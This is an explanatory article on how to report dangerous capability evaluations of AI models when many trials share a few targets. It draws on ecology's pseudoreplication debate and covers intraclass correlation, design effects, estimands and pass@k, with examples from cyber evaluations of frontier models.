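# How to report dangerous capability evaluations when many trials share a few targets

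## Why are 200 trials on eight targets not 200 pieces of evidence?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or can help a person do it. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, but some developers also test for help with chemical or nuclear weapons and for the ability to carry out AI research without supervision. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts even an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. A cyber evaluation might give the model a program with a known flaw and ask it to break in. A biology evaluation might give novices a laboratory task, some with access to the model and some without, and measure the uplift, which is how much access to the model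 improves their performance.

The companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time) run many of these tests themselves. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and independent groups run others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on these outside evaluators but often give them limited access to the model and little time with it.

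Important decisions depend on the results of these evaluations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks, which name capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers use evaluations to judge whether a model has any of those capabilities, and then decide on safeguards or further development. Evaluations also inform decisions outside the frameworks. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its hacking ability, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company's framework did not require this. In November the company delayed another model by six weeks to strengthen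 safeguards against unauthorized hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

### Trials, targets and the usual calculation

A trial is one attempt, by a model or by a person using a model, at one target. The target may be a software flaw, a simulated network, a laboratory task or a question. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network that AISI built, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April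 2026 Mythos Preview attacked the network ten times and took it over completely three times. That is ten trials on one target, with a success rate of 30%.

A network like that takes a lot of work to build, whereas an eleventh attempt takes little more than computing time. This is probably the main reason evaluations so often have many trials and few targets. One exception is CyberGym, a public benchmark that Anthropic also used on Mythos Preview. It has 1,507 tasks, and the model tried each one once.

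A success rate measured over a limited number of trials depends partly on luck. If an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, the measured rates would scatter around the true rate, and the standard error is the typical size of that scatter. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the observed rate, computed so that about 95 of every 100 repetitions would produce a range containing the true rate.

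The eight-target example is an invented data set in which an evaluator picks eight software flaws and lets a model attack each one 25 times.

| Target | Trials | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| 3 | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| 6 | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| 7 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

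The usual calculation uses only the bottom row. When every trial ends in success or failure, the standard error of a success rate p from n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 23.6% to 36.4%. An evaluator using this textbook formula would report "30%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 36%", which looks fairly precise.

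Dividing by 200 is valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict the outcome of another. The trials in the example aren't independent, because one success against target 2 is strong evidence that the model will succeed there again, and a few failures against target 7 suggest that it will keep failing there.

The counts rule out 200 independent trials that each have a 30% chance of success. Under that assumption, each target would have about a 97% chance of yielding between 3 and 12 successes, but only targets 3 and 4 fall in that range. About one target in 7,500 would have no successes, yet two of the eight in the example have none. The chance of 25 successes in 25 trials would be less than one in ten trillion.

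Miller (2024) warns against this kind of pooling in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model testing. The simple formula for the standard error holds when each question is a separate draw from a large pool of possible questions. Several answers to the same question are not separate draws, so a standard error computed across all the answers is wrong, and collecting more answers to the same questions does not fix it.

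### How alike are two trials on the same target?

A cluster is a group of trials whose outcomes are related because they share something. In the example, the 25 trials on each target form a cluster. Medical researchers have dealt with clusters for decades, because their studies often assign a treatment to whole medical practices but count individual patients, and patients of the same practice tend to resemble each other. The standard measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is 0 when two trials in the same cluster are no more alike than any two trials, and 1 when trials in the same cluster always have the same outcome.

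The definition uses two variances, a variance being an average squared distance from the mean. Write B for the variance between targets, that is, how far the targets' true success rates lie from one another. Write W for the variance within targets, that is, how far single trials scatter around the rate of their own target. Then, as Kerry and Bland (1998), in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, set out for patients and practices:

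ICC = B / (B + W)

Both variances come from the table. A single trial with success chance p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and largest at 50%. Averaging this over the eight targets, with a small correction because each target's rate is an estimate, gives W = 0.0525. The eight observed rates have a variance of 0.182. Chance accounts for W/25 of that, or about 0.002, because even equally hard targets would not produce identical counts. Subtracting it leaves B = 0.180. The estimated ICC is 0.180/(0.180 + 0.0525), or 0.77.

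What this does to the precision of the 30% follows in a few lines. Suppose there are k targets with m trials each.

- The observed rate on one target has variance B + W/m. Averaging over m trials shrinks the luck but leaves the target's own difficulty where it was.
- The average over k targets therefore has variance (B + W/m)/k.
- If all mk trials were independent, each with the full variance B + W, the average would have variance (B + W)/(mk).
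- Dividing the clustered variance by the independent one gives (mB + W)/(B + W). Since B/(B + W) is the ICC and W/(B + W) is 1 − ICC, this equals m × ICC + 1 − ICC, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish named this ratio the design effect in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. It is how many times larger the variance of an average is with clustered trials than with the same number of independent trials. Dividing the trial count by the design effect gives Kish's effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would have given the same precision.

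In the eight-target example, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.77, or about 20, so the effective sample size is about 10. The 200 trials estimate the success rate on flaws of this kind about as precisely as one attempt at each of ten unrelated flaws. Because the standard error scales with the square root of the variance, the standard error of 3.2 points is too small by a factor of more than four. A correct interval is wider by at least that factor, and evaluators usually calculate it with cluster-robust methods, which allow for dependence within each target.

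The same 25 trials on each of eight targets can be worth very different amounts, depending on the ICC:

| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 135 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 34 |
| 0.77 | about 20 | about 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 8 |

The 200 trials count as 200 pieces of evidence if the ICC is 0, because the target then makes no difference to the outcome. At an ICC of 1, all 25 trials on a target have the same outcome, so the evaluator has only eight pieces of evidence, and running more trials on the same targets would not add any.

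Medical researchers mostly work near the top of this table. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) puts the usual ICC in studies of people at 0.01 to 0.02. Even an ICC that low can weaken a study. In the paper's worked example, four doctors recruit 32 patients each. With an ICC of 0.017, the 128 patients count as 84 independent ones, and the chance of detecting the effect the study was designed to find drops from 80% to 61%. Sites in a disease survey can differ more. PlasmoGenEpi's tutorial on such surveys, *The Design Effect*, gives an example in which 250 samples with a design effect of 5.56 are equivalent to about 44 independent samples. The tutorial also cautions against comparing design effects across studies, because they grow with the number of samples per site, while the ICC does not.

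The ICC is likely to be higher when a model attacks the same flaw repeatedly than when patients share a doctor. Patients of one doctor may share a neighbourhood and an income bracket, but they are still different people. Twenty-five trials on one flaw share the flaw, the model and usually the instructions, and differ only in the model's random choices. The 0.77 comes from an invented example, so a real evaluation has to estimate its own ICC from the counts for each target. Kerry and Bland cite the statistician Allan Donner's recommendation that researchers publish the rate they observed in every cluster, because others need those rates to estimate the variation between clusters when they plan their own studies.

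### Luck within a target, differences between targets

The letters W and B stand for two sources of variation that behave quite differently when an evaluator tries to reduce them.

A second run of the same evaluation would give slightly different counts because of luck within each target. Target 3 yielded 6 successes in 25 trials, and another 25 might easily yield 3 or 9. More trials on the same target reduce this kind of uncertainty, as far as the evaluator's budget allows.

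A second evaluation with eight other flaws might give a very different rate because targets differ from one another. If the evaluator had picked one more flaw like target 1 and one fewer like target 8, the total would have been 85 successes instead of 60, or 42.5% instead of 30%. Testing more targets would reduce this uncertainty, but repeating the trials on the original eight would not.

In the example, the variance of the overall rate is B/8 + W/200, or 0.0225 + 0.0003, so luck within targets makes up only about 1% of it. Running 2,500 trials on each target instead of 25 would therefore reduce the variance by only about 1%. Miller derives the same limit for question-and-answer tests, where more answers to the same questions hardly change the standard error once the luck left after averaging repeated answers is small compared with the spread between questions.

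An average score doesn't show how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, and the questions differed more. On the logic problems, the models were less consistent across attempts, and the questions differed less. Extra attempts at the same questions would therefore have improved the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

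How much the differences between targets matter depends on what the reader wants to know. The evaluator measured these eight flaws quite thoroughly, so someone who only has to patch them needs to consider only chance variation between trials on the same target. Someone who wants to know how the model would perform against other software must also account for differences between targets, and has about ten trials' worth of evidence. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, similarly asks what a safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports.

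A report of such an evaluation needs to state what the 30% success rate is a rate of, because 30% doesn't describe any of the eight targets. It also needs to get the uncertainty right, because the interval of 23.6% to 36.4% badly understates it for any claim about flaws in general. Finally, it needs to show how much the result depends on individual targets. Targets 1 and 2 account for 49 of the 60 successes, which a reader can't learn from a rate and an interval, even a correct one. Real evaluations can be just as lopsided. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview attack the Firefox 147 browser's JavaScript engine in 250 trials, nearly all the successes came from the same two bugs.

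## What did ecologists learn from their dispute over pseudoreplication?

Ecologists often take many measurements in only a few places, because sampling another pond or hillside costs far more than taking another sample from the first one. They have argued since 1984 about what conclusions such data can support. That year, Stuart Hurlbert, a biologist at San Diego State University, gave the name "pseudoreplication" to a common mistake in their analyses. The argument later spread to animal behaviour and other fields.

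### Hurlbert's definition and survey

An ecologist who fertilizes one pond, leaves another alone and takes 20 water samples from each has 40 measurements but only two experimental units. An experimental unit is the smallest thing to which a researcher independently assigns a treatment, which here is the pond. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined pseudoreplication as testing statistically for a treatment's effect when the researcher has not replicated the treatment or the replicates are not independent. Treating the 40 water samples as replicates might well produce a significant difference between the ponds, but the fertilizer may not have caused it, because any two ponds differ even without fertilizer.

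Taking 20 samples from one pond is a mistake only when the researcher uses the variation among them to support a claim about more than that pond. In Hurlbert's example, a researcher fills eight mesh bags with maple leaves, sinks them all at one spot on the bottom of a lake, where the water is a metre deep, and measures the decay after a month. The average is a sound measurement for that spot but weak evidence about the whole lake at that depth.

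Suppose the researcher also sinks eight bags at one spot ten metres down and finds a significant difference. The test shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth is the cause, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert counted the spots as the units and the bags only as measuring instruments.

Hurlbert read 156 papers, most of them from the late 1970s, to find out how common the mistake was. The papers reported 176 field experiments, and pseudoreplication occurred in 48 of them, or 27%. The mistake was only possible in the 101 experiments that reported statistical tests, and among those the share was 48%.

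| Subject | Experiments | With pseudoreplication | Share of experiments with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshwater plankton | 48 | 5 | 26% |
| Seabed life | 57 | 18 | 62% |
| Small mammals | 24 | 12 | 57% |
| Other | 47 | 13 | 41% |
| All | 176 | 48 | 48% |

Plankton experiments are the easiest to run in the field and small-mammal experiments are among the hardest, which probably explains much of the gap between them. The papers were not a random sample. When 11 graduate students surveyed other journals and topics, including laboratory work, they found pseudoreplication in 26% of the 191 studies that used statistical tests and clearly described their designs.

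Neuroscientists were making the same mistake a quarter of a century later. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers. Lazic suspected it in another 36%, but those papers gave too little information to be sure.

Laboratory biologists usually ask the question as what N, the sample size, should be. A researcher who gives a drug to three mice and a placebo to three others, then measures 50 neurons in each, has 300 measurements, but N is six. If the researcher instead divides one mouse's cells among 20 dishes and treats each dish separately, N is 20 for the drug's effect on that mouse's cells and one for its effect on mice in general. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What Exactly Is 'N' in Cell Culture and Animal Experiments?*, therefore distinguish between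 what researchers want to draw conclusions about, what they treat and what they measure. The same distinction applies to an uplift study, where the units are whole teams if the evaluator gives or denies access to a model team by team.

### Simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication

In simple pseudoreplication, each treatment has only one unit, and the researcher counts several samples from that unit as replicates. Hurlbert used an invented field of beetles to show that taking more samples makes a false positive more likely. One half of the field has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that does nothing to beetles, then compares samples from the two halves. A sound test would give a significant result 5% of the time by chance. This comparison gives one 6% of the time with three samples from each half, 16% with 30 and 88%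 with 300.

With enough samples, the test detects a real difference between the halves that the herbicide didn't cause. If the researcher had picked small plots at random across the whole field and sprayed half of them, the false positive rate would have stayed at 5%, however many plots there were.

Temporal pseudoreplication is the same mistake made with repeated measurements over time. An ecologist might sample one treated pond and one untreated pond every week for ten weeks and count the weeks as ten replicates. Anything unusual about the treated pond in the first week, apart from the treatment, may well still be there in the tenth.

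In sacrificial pseudoreplication, the researcher has genuine replicates but merges their data before the analysis, sacrificing the information about how much the replicates differ. Hurlbert invented an example in which a researcher tests whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles. The researcher fences foxes out of two plots, leaves two others open and traps voles in all four.

| Plot | Males | Females | Share male |
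|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, plot 1 | 22 | 13 | 63% |
| Pair A, plot 2 | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| Pair B, plot 1 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Pair B, plot 2 | 97 | 130 | 43% |

When the plots in each pair are merged, pair A has 61% males and pair B has 44%, and the difference is significant in a chi-square test on the 303 voles. But three of the four plots have similar sex ratios, and the result comes from the fourth, which supplied 227 of the voles. If every plot counts equally, the averages are 59.5% and 51.5% males. A t test on the four plot percentages gives a p-value of about 0.47, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost half the time.

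Merging the trials of the eight-target example into 60 successes out of 200 corresponds to sacrificial pseudoreplication, because the usual calculation ignores how much the success rates differ between targets. When an evaluator runs every trial on one target, as AISI did with its simulated corporate network, the results can't show how much targets differ. Using AISI's ten trials to calculate a confidence interval for the model's success against networks in general would be simple pseudoreplication.

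Hurlbert also used the term "implicit pseudoreplication" for papers that contain no statistical test but report standard errors or confidence intervals from within single units and treat them as conclusive. An evaluator makes much the same mistake if they present "30%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 36%" as a finding about software flaws in general.

### Must a large experiment have replicates?

The 1984 paper won the American Statistical Association's award for the best paper in biometry that year. More than 610 publications had cited it by the time Hurlbert looked back on it in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993). Lauri Oksanen, an ecologist at Umeå University in Sweden, thought his colleagues had accepted it too readily.

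Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, argued that ecologists should put the right scale before replication, because the demand for replicates pushes them towards experiments too small to answer their questions. They can grow microbes in dozens of jars, but a positive result in jars only suggests that the hypothesis is worth testing in a forest or a lake. Some hypotheses concern gradients across a whole landscape, and there may be only one such landscape.

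He also argued that some predictions can be tested without replicates, because a hypothesis about all systems of a certain kind must hold for any one of them. For example, an ecologist who predicts that removing a predator will transform rocky shores can test this on one stretch of shore, with another as a control, provided the predicted change is far larger than any that such shores normally undergo. Several classic seashore experiments had this design.

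Oksanen set out the reasoning in a formula. Write S for the probability that random variation in sampling and measurement produced the observed difference, and L for the probability that some local factor other than the treatment did. The probability p of seeing the difference when the treatment has no effect is then:

p = S + L − S × L

Statistical analysis gives S, but L has to come from knowledge of the system. If S is 0.01 and L is 0.20, p is about 0.21, and more samples cannot bring it below 0.20. If experienced ecologists agree that L is practically zero, p is about equal to S.

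Oksanen added that other researchers could supply the replicates later by repeating the experiment elsewhere and combining the results in a meta-analysis. He thought the original researcher should still report error bars, even from a single site. He also asked referees to avoid the word "pseudoreplication" because it stigmatized a reasonable way of testing predictions.

Hurlbert replied in 2004, in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, that Oksanen had misunderstood the term. Pseudoreplication is an error of analysis and interpretation, so a researcher can run an experiment without replicates and not commit it. Hurlbert had praised two such projects in his 1984 paper, the deforestation of a watershed at Hubbard Brook in New Hampshire and the fertilization of whole lakes in Canada. Both had demonstrated their effects convincingly with almost no statistical tests.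 Hurlbert also admitted that his original abstract had wrongly implied that a valid test always requires replicates. A researcher who gives each of several plots a different amount of fertilizer can test for a trend without replicates.

Hurlbert was less willing to accept the argument from prediction. Two sites always differ, so a test with enough samples will find a significant difference between them. Even if the treatment does nothing, that difference will be in the predicted direction half the time. He thought Oksanen's advice suited only the few experiments whose effect was sure to be much larger than the background variation. He also doubted that a meta-analysis could make up for the noise in the studies it combined.

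In *The devil lies in details*, Oksanen answered that Hurlbert's coin toss applies only to predictions about direction. His own predictions were of large, specific changes. For example, voles on lake islands without predators should become far more numerous than on the mainland and destroy the woody plants. Ordinary differences between two sites would rarely produce that result. He also pointed to the collapse of prickly pear cactus in Australia after people introduced a moth that eats it. The introduction had neither replicates nor a control, yet Oksanen knew of nobody who thought it wrong to credit the moth.

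This is a good answer for dramatic effects, but it helps much less with a success rate of 30%, because a model's results on eight other flaws could easily be quite different.

By the end of their exchange, Hurlbert and Oksanen agreed on more than their tone suggested. Hurlbert opposed automatically rejecting experiments without replicates. Oksanen accepted the term "pseudoreplication" for the practice of presenting a contrast between imperfectly designed treatments and controls as a statistically demonstrated effect. He proposed calling large studies without replicates "experimental events", and he left readers to judge whether any other explanation was plausible.

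Both sides therefore accept that an unreplicated study can be informative, but that its statistics apply only to the units studied. Any wider conclusion needs a further argument, for instance that nothing else could have caused so large a change. Cottenie and De Meester (2003) had made the same distinction in *Comment to Oksanen (2001)*, arguing that one sample is enough to confirm something about an individual system, but that a claim about a population of systems requires replication.

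Ecologists still disagreed about error bars. In 1984 Hurlbert urged editors to forbid them where they were likely to mislead readers about a treatment's effect, while Oksanen considered it rude to leave them out. An evaluator can satisfy both by printing an interval for each target and stating that it describes only that target.

Davies and Gray (2015) made a more practical complaint in *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn from natural experiments*. A wildfire or a flood happens once, in one place, and ecologists can't arrange another. If reviewers reject studies of such events as pseudoreplicated, fairly or not, useful evidence goes unpublished. Hurlbert conceded much of this in 2004, but reviewers don't always follow him. They could reject an AI evaluation with one elaborate target for the same reason, and the evaluator's best protection is to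 limit the claim to that target from the start.

### Can researchers simply test for independence?

Schank and Koehnle (2009) attacked the concept more directly in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, published in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*. They objected to what they called the doctrine of pseudoreplication, a set of rules for making measurements independent and choosing the right statistical test. After several colleagues commented, Koehnle and Schank (2009) maintained in *An Ancient Black Art* that following these rules can itself lead to problems in design and analysis. Coss (2009) took their side in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses*, arguing that researchers should test the hypothesis that repeated sampling over time destroys independence.

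In his reply, *The ancient black art and transdisciplinary extent of pseudoreplication*, Hurlbert complained that his critics never made clear which beliefs their "doctrine" included. Freeberg and Lucas also disagreed with the critics in their comment, *Pseudoreplication is (still) a problem*.

Coss is right that dependence is a matter of fact. But researchers can draw unsupported conclusions when a test fails to detect it, as Hurlbert's vole example shows. A researcher might first check whether the two plots in pair B differ. The voles are 60% male in one plot and 43% male in the other, but one plot has only 25 voles, so the difference isn't significant. The researcher therefore merges the plots and reports an effect of foxes that the data don't support. In his 2004 reply, Hurlbert noted that at least three textbooks essentially recommended this procedure.

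Targets 3 and 4 of the eight-target example would also pass such a check. The model succeeded in 6 of 25 trials against one and 3 of 25 against the other. The first rate is double the second, but the difference is not significant in a chi-square test (p = 0.27). It is safer to estimate how strongly outcomes depend on the target and allow for that dependence. In the example, it is measured by the intraclass correlation of 0.77.

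Colegrave and Ruxton (2018) took a middle position in *Using Biological Insight and Pragmatism When Thinking about Pseudoreplication*. They argued that whether two measurements are independent enough for a given purpose depends partly on the biology of the system, so statistical technique alone won't settle it and competent researchers can disagree about the same study. Evaluators face similar judgments about software. For example, someone who understands the code has to decide whether two flaws caused by the same programming error should count as one target.

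### Words, faces and birdsong

Psychologists encountered this problem a decade before Hurlbert named it. Suppose a researcher times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that the verbs take longer. Analyses at the time typically tested whether the result would hold for other people, but not for other words. Herbert Clark criticized this in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Statisticians call a factor fixed when the conclusion concerns only the items tested, and random when those items represent a larger set. The researcher wants to draw a conclusion about verbs in general, but the 20 verbs may happen to include a few unusually difficult ones, and testing another 1,000 people on the same words wouldn't correct for that.

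Clark recommended combining two test statistics. F₁ reflects how consistent the difference is across people, and F₂ how consistent it is across words. The combined statistic is:

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 30 and F₂ is 3, min F′ is 2.7. Testing far more people might raise F₁ to 3,000, but min F′ would still be 3.0, because it can never exceed the smaller of F₁ and F₂. In a study of this size, significance usually requires a value of about 4, so the researcher would need to include more words.

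Almost forty years later, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) found that the same mistake was widespread in social psychology, where participants often judge a set of photographs or short descriptions of people. *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* shows that ignoring the differences between stimuli can greatly increase false positives. It recommends statistical models that treat both participants and stimuli as samples.

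Pseudoreplication was also a problem in birdsong research. To find out whether birds respond more strongly to their local dialect, researchers would play one recording of each dialect to many birds. Donald Kroodsma objected in 1989 that the birds might be reacting to something peculiar to one recording, so each dialect needed several recordings, however many birds the researchers tested.

These cases resemble AI evaluations more closely than ponds do. A model faces targets as a reader faces words, so adding trials on the same targets is like adding readers of the same words. Evaluators seldom draw flaws at random from a list of all flaws, just as psychologists seldom draw words at random from a dictionary. Anyone who treats either as a random sample needs to justify that assumption. An evaluator who doesn't want to make it can restrict the conclusion to the targets tested.

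### Does the analogy hold for AI trials?

By 2026 papers on AI had begun to use the term pseudoreplication. It doesn't fit every evaluation equally well, because Hurlbert wrote mainly about experiments that compare treatments, and an evaluation of a single model usually has no treatment. The evaluator only measures how often the model succeeds, much as the researcher with eight leaf bags measures decay. In studies of this kind, Hurlbert wrote, pseudoreplication arises when the researcher samples a smaller space than the conclusion covers. An evaluator does this by testing eight flaws and drawing a conclusion about flaws in general.

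When an evaluator compares two models, the model is the treatment. Most of the ecologists Hurlbert discussed could give each plot only one treatment, but an evaluator can run both models against fresh copies of every target. In the closest case in Hurlbert's 1984 paper, a researcher scatters bags of oak and maple leaves at random over one small patch of lake bottom. This is a valid test of which leaves rot faster in that patch, but not elsewhere in the lake. Similarly, repeated trials against target 3 are replicates for comparing how well the two models do against that target, but only repeated measurements for comparing how well they do against software flaws of that kind.

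Earlier trials are also less likely to affect later ones than in ecological sampling, because an evaluator can usually restore a target to its starting state. Temporal pseudoreplication is therefore a minor concern, unless the model keeps notes between attempts or the developer changes the model partway through.

However, evaluators can easily narrow the interval by rerunning trials on the same targets. With 2,500 trials on each of the eight targets and the same success rates, the usual calculation would give an interval of 29.4% to 30.6%, although the extra trials would add almost no information about other flaws. The beetle researcher's error similarly grew with every extra sample.

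Oksanen's argument about scale also applies to expensive targets. AISI could have had many more targets if it had built small puzzles instead of a 32-step corporate network, but the puzzles would have resembled a real attack much less. A single success is enough for some claims. The first time Mythos Preview took over the network, it proved that it could do so under those conditions. Estimating how often it would take over other networks requires testing it on them.

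Hurlbert's warning about shared accidents also applies to capability evaluations. In one of his examples, all the aquaria in a treatment share a water supply, so a contaminant in one tank soon reaches the rest. Trials on the same target usually share their software, instructions and scoring. If the program that checks for success on target 7 were broken, it would record all 25 trials as failures, along with any further trials on that target.

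The eight-target example avoids one fault of the vole study, in which the plot with the most voles dominated the result. Each target has 25 trials, so merging the trials leaves the average at 30% and distorts only the interval. With unequal counts, merging would also change the rate. If the evaluator ran another 100 trials on target 1 and the model succeeded every time, the merged rate would rise to 53% (160 successes in 300 trials), while the average of the eight targets' rates would still be 30%.

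## What question is the success rate meant to answer?

After 100 extra successes on target 1, the success rate in the eight-target example is 53% over all trials, but the average of the targets' success rates is still 30%. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different quantities, and the evaluator has to decide which one the reader needs. In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity that a figure should estimate.

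The same runs can yield very different success rates, depending on how successes are counted. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raises scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points over counting single attempts (Huang, 2026, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*). A reader who sees only "success rate" can't tell which method was used.

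### These targets, or others like them?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, defines two measures that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those. In the eight-target example, benchmark accuracy is the model's average true success rate on targets 1 to 8. Generalized accuracy is its average true success rate across the population of software flaws that the eight represent.

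The best estimate of both may well be 30%, but the uncertainty differs. When NIST compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they included uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new safeguard lowers the success rate on the same eight flaws, but most readers of a dangerous capability evaluation need generalized accuracy.

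### What do hand-picked targets represent?

Generalized accuracy has a definite value only if the population of targets is defined. If an evaluator draws eight flaws at random from a public list, the population is that list. Most evaluators instead pick targets by hand, perhaps because a flaw is easy to reproduce or tests a particular technique. Statistical models usually assume random sampling anyway. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which examines a popular measure of how long a task AI models can complete, describes the tasks as "thought to be sampled from some relevant task distribution".

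The rules for choosing targets can at least show what the population leaves out. The web section of the cyber benchmark in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 applications. Its builders excluded vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit only with inside knowledge of the code, deliberately mixed different types, and planted 36 of the vulnerabilities themselves. The results might extend to vulnerabilities that an outsider can find through an application's public interface, but the builders chose the mix, and it may not match the mix on the internet.

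Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark built on real systems, responds to a similar problem. When the evaluator knows the solution in advance, the test covers only routes that somebody has planted or documented. In biology, errors added to published laboratory protocols are a different population from real experimental failures. Batalis points out that a model that can spot the added errors may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

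One option is to define the population as all the targets that the same team might have picked by the same procedure. An interval for generalized accuracy then shows how much the result might have changed if the team had picked eight other targets. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the flaws the team picks resemble those attackers find. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) notes the same limitation in its own model. The model treats tasks as independent draws from a common population, which may not suit deliberately selected tasks, and more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix.

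If the evaluator can't name any population, generalized accuracy is undefined and an interval for it is meaningless. The evaluator can still report benchmark accuracy, but any wider claim needs a separate argument, for instance that flaws of this kind are common in widely used software. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), which used a benchmark of 15 tasks, similarly limited its findings to the configurations it evaluated.

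### Several rates from the same 200 trials

Once the evaluator has settled which targets the figure concerns, there are still several ways to summarize them.

The mean over targets is 30%, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds against a target picked at random from the eight. This is the right figure for predicting totals. If attackers spread 1,000 attempts evenly over such targets, about 300 attempts would succeed.

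The median success rate across targets is 8%, halfway between target 4 (12%) and target 5 (4%). It describes a target of middling difficulty and does not reflect how easy the easiest ones are. If the success rate on target 1 fell from 100% to 20%, the median would still be 8%. The median is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own, but the gap between 8% and 30% is a sign that a few targets account for most of the successes.

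The model solved 6 of the 8 targets at least once. This share shows how many targets the model can solve, but it depends on the number of trials. With five trials per target, chosen at random from the 25, the model would have solved 3.7 of the 8 on average. An evaluator who reports that a model "solved 75% of targets" therefore needs to add "in 25 attempts each".

The model solved only 2 of the 8 targets in more than half of the trials. There is no agreed threshold for solving a target "reliably". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* considers success rates of 50% and 80%, and either threshold would give 2 of 8 here. García-Carrasco's team set a stricter standard, success in all five repetitions. Their best configuration succeeded in 98.7% of all attempts but met that standard on 14 of 15 tasks.

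These figures can differ widely in real cyber evaluations. In the web section of *AgentCyberRange*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attacked each application three times. It found 16% of the vulnerabilities in an average attempt and 28% in at least one of the three. It found at least one vulnerability in 12 of the 15 applications, or 80%. An intruder may need only one vulnerability per application, though not every vulnerability gives control of the whole system.

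Partial progress is another estimand. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts (30%), but on average it completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). The takeover rate matters more if an attacker needs full control, while average progress is more relevant if attackers could do serious damage on the way.

### Why must pass@k be computed target by target?

An attacker who fails can often try again. The chance that at least one of k attempts on the same target succeeds, called pass@k, can be far higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

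If a single attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For k = 10, the eight-target example gives:

| Target | Success rate | Chance of success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 24% | 94% |
| 4 | 12% | 72% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% |
| 6 | 4% | 34% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 30% | 54% |

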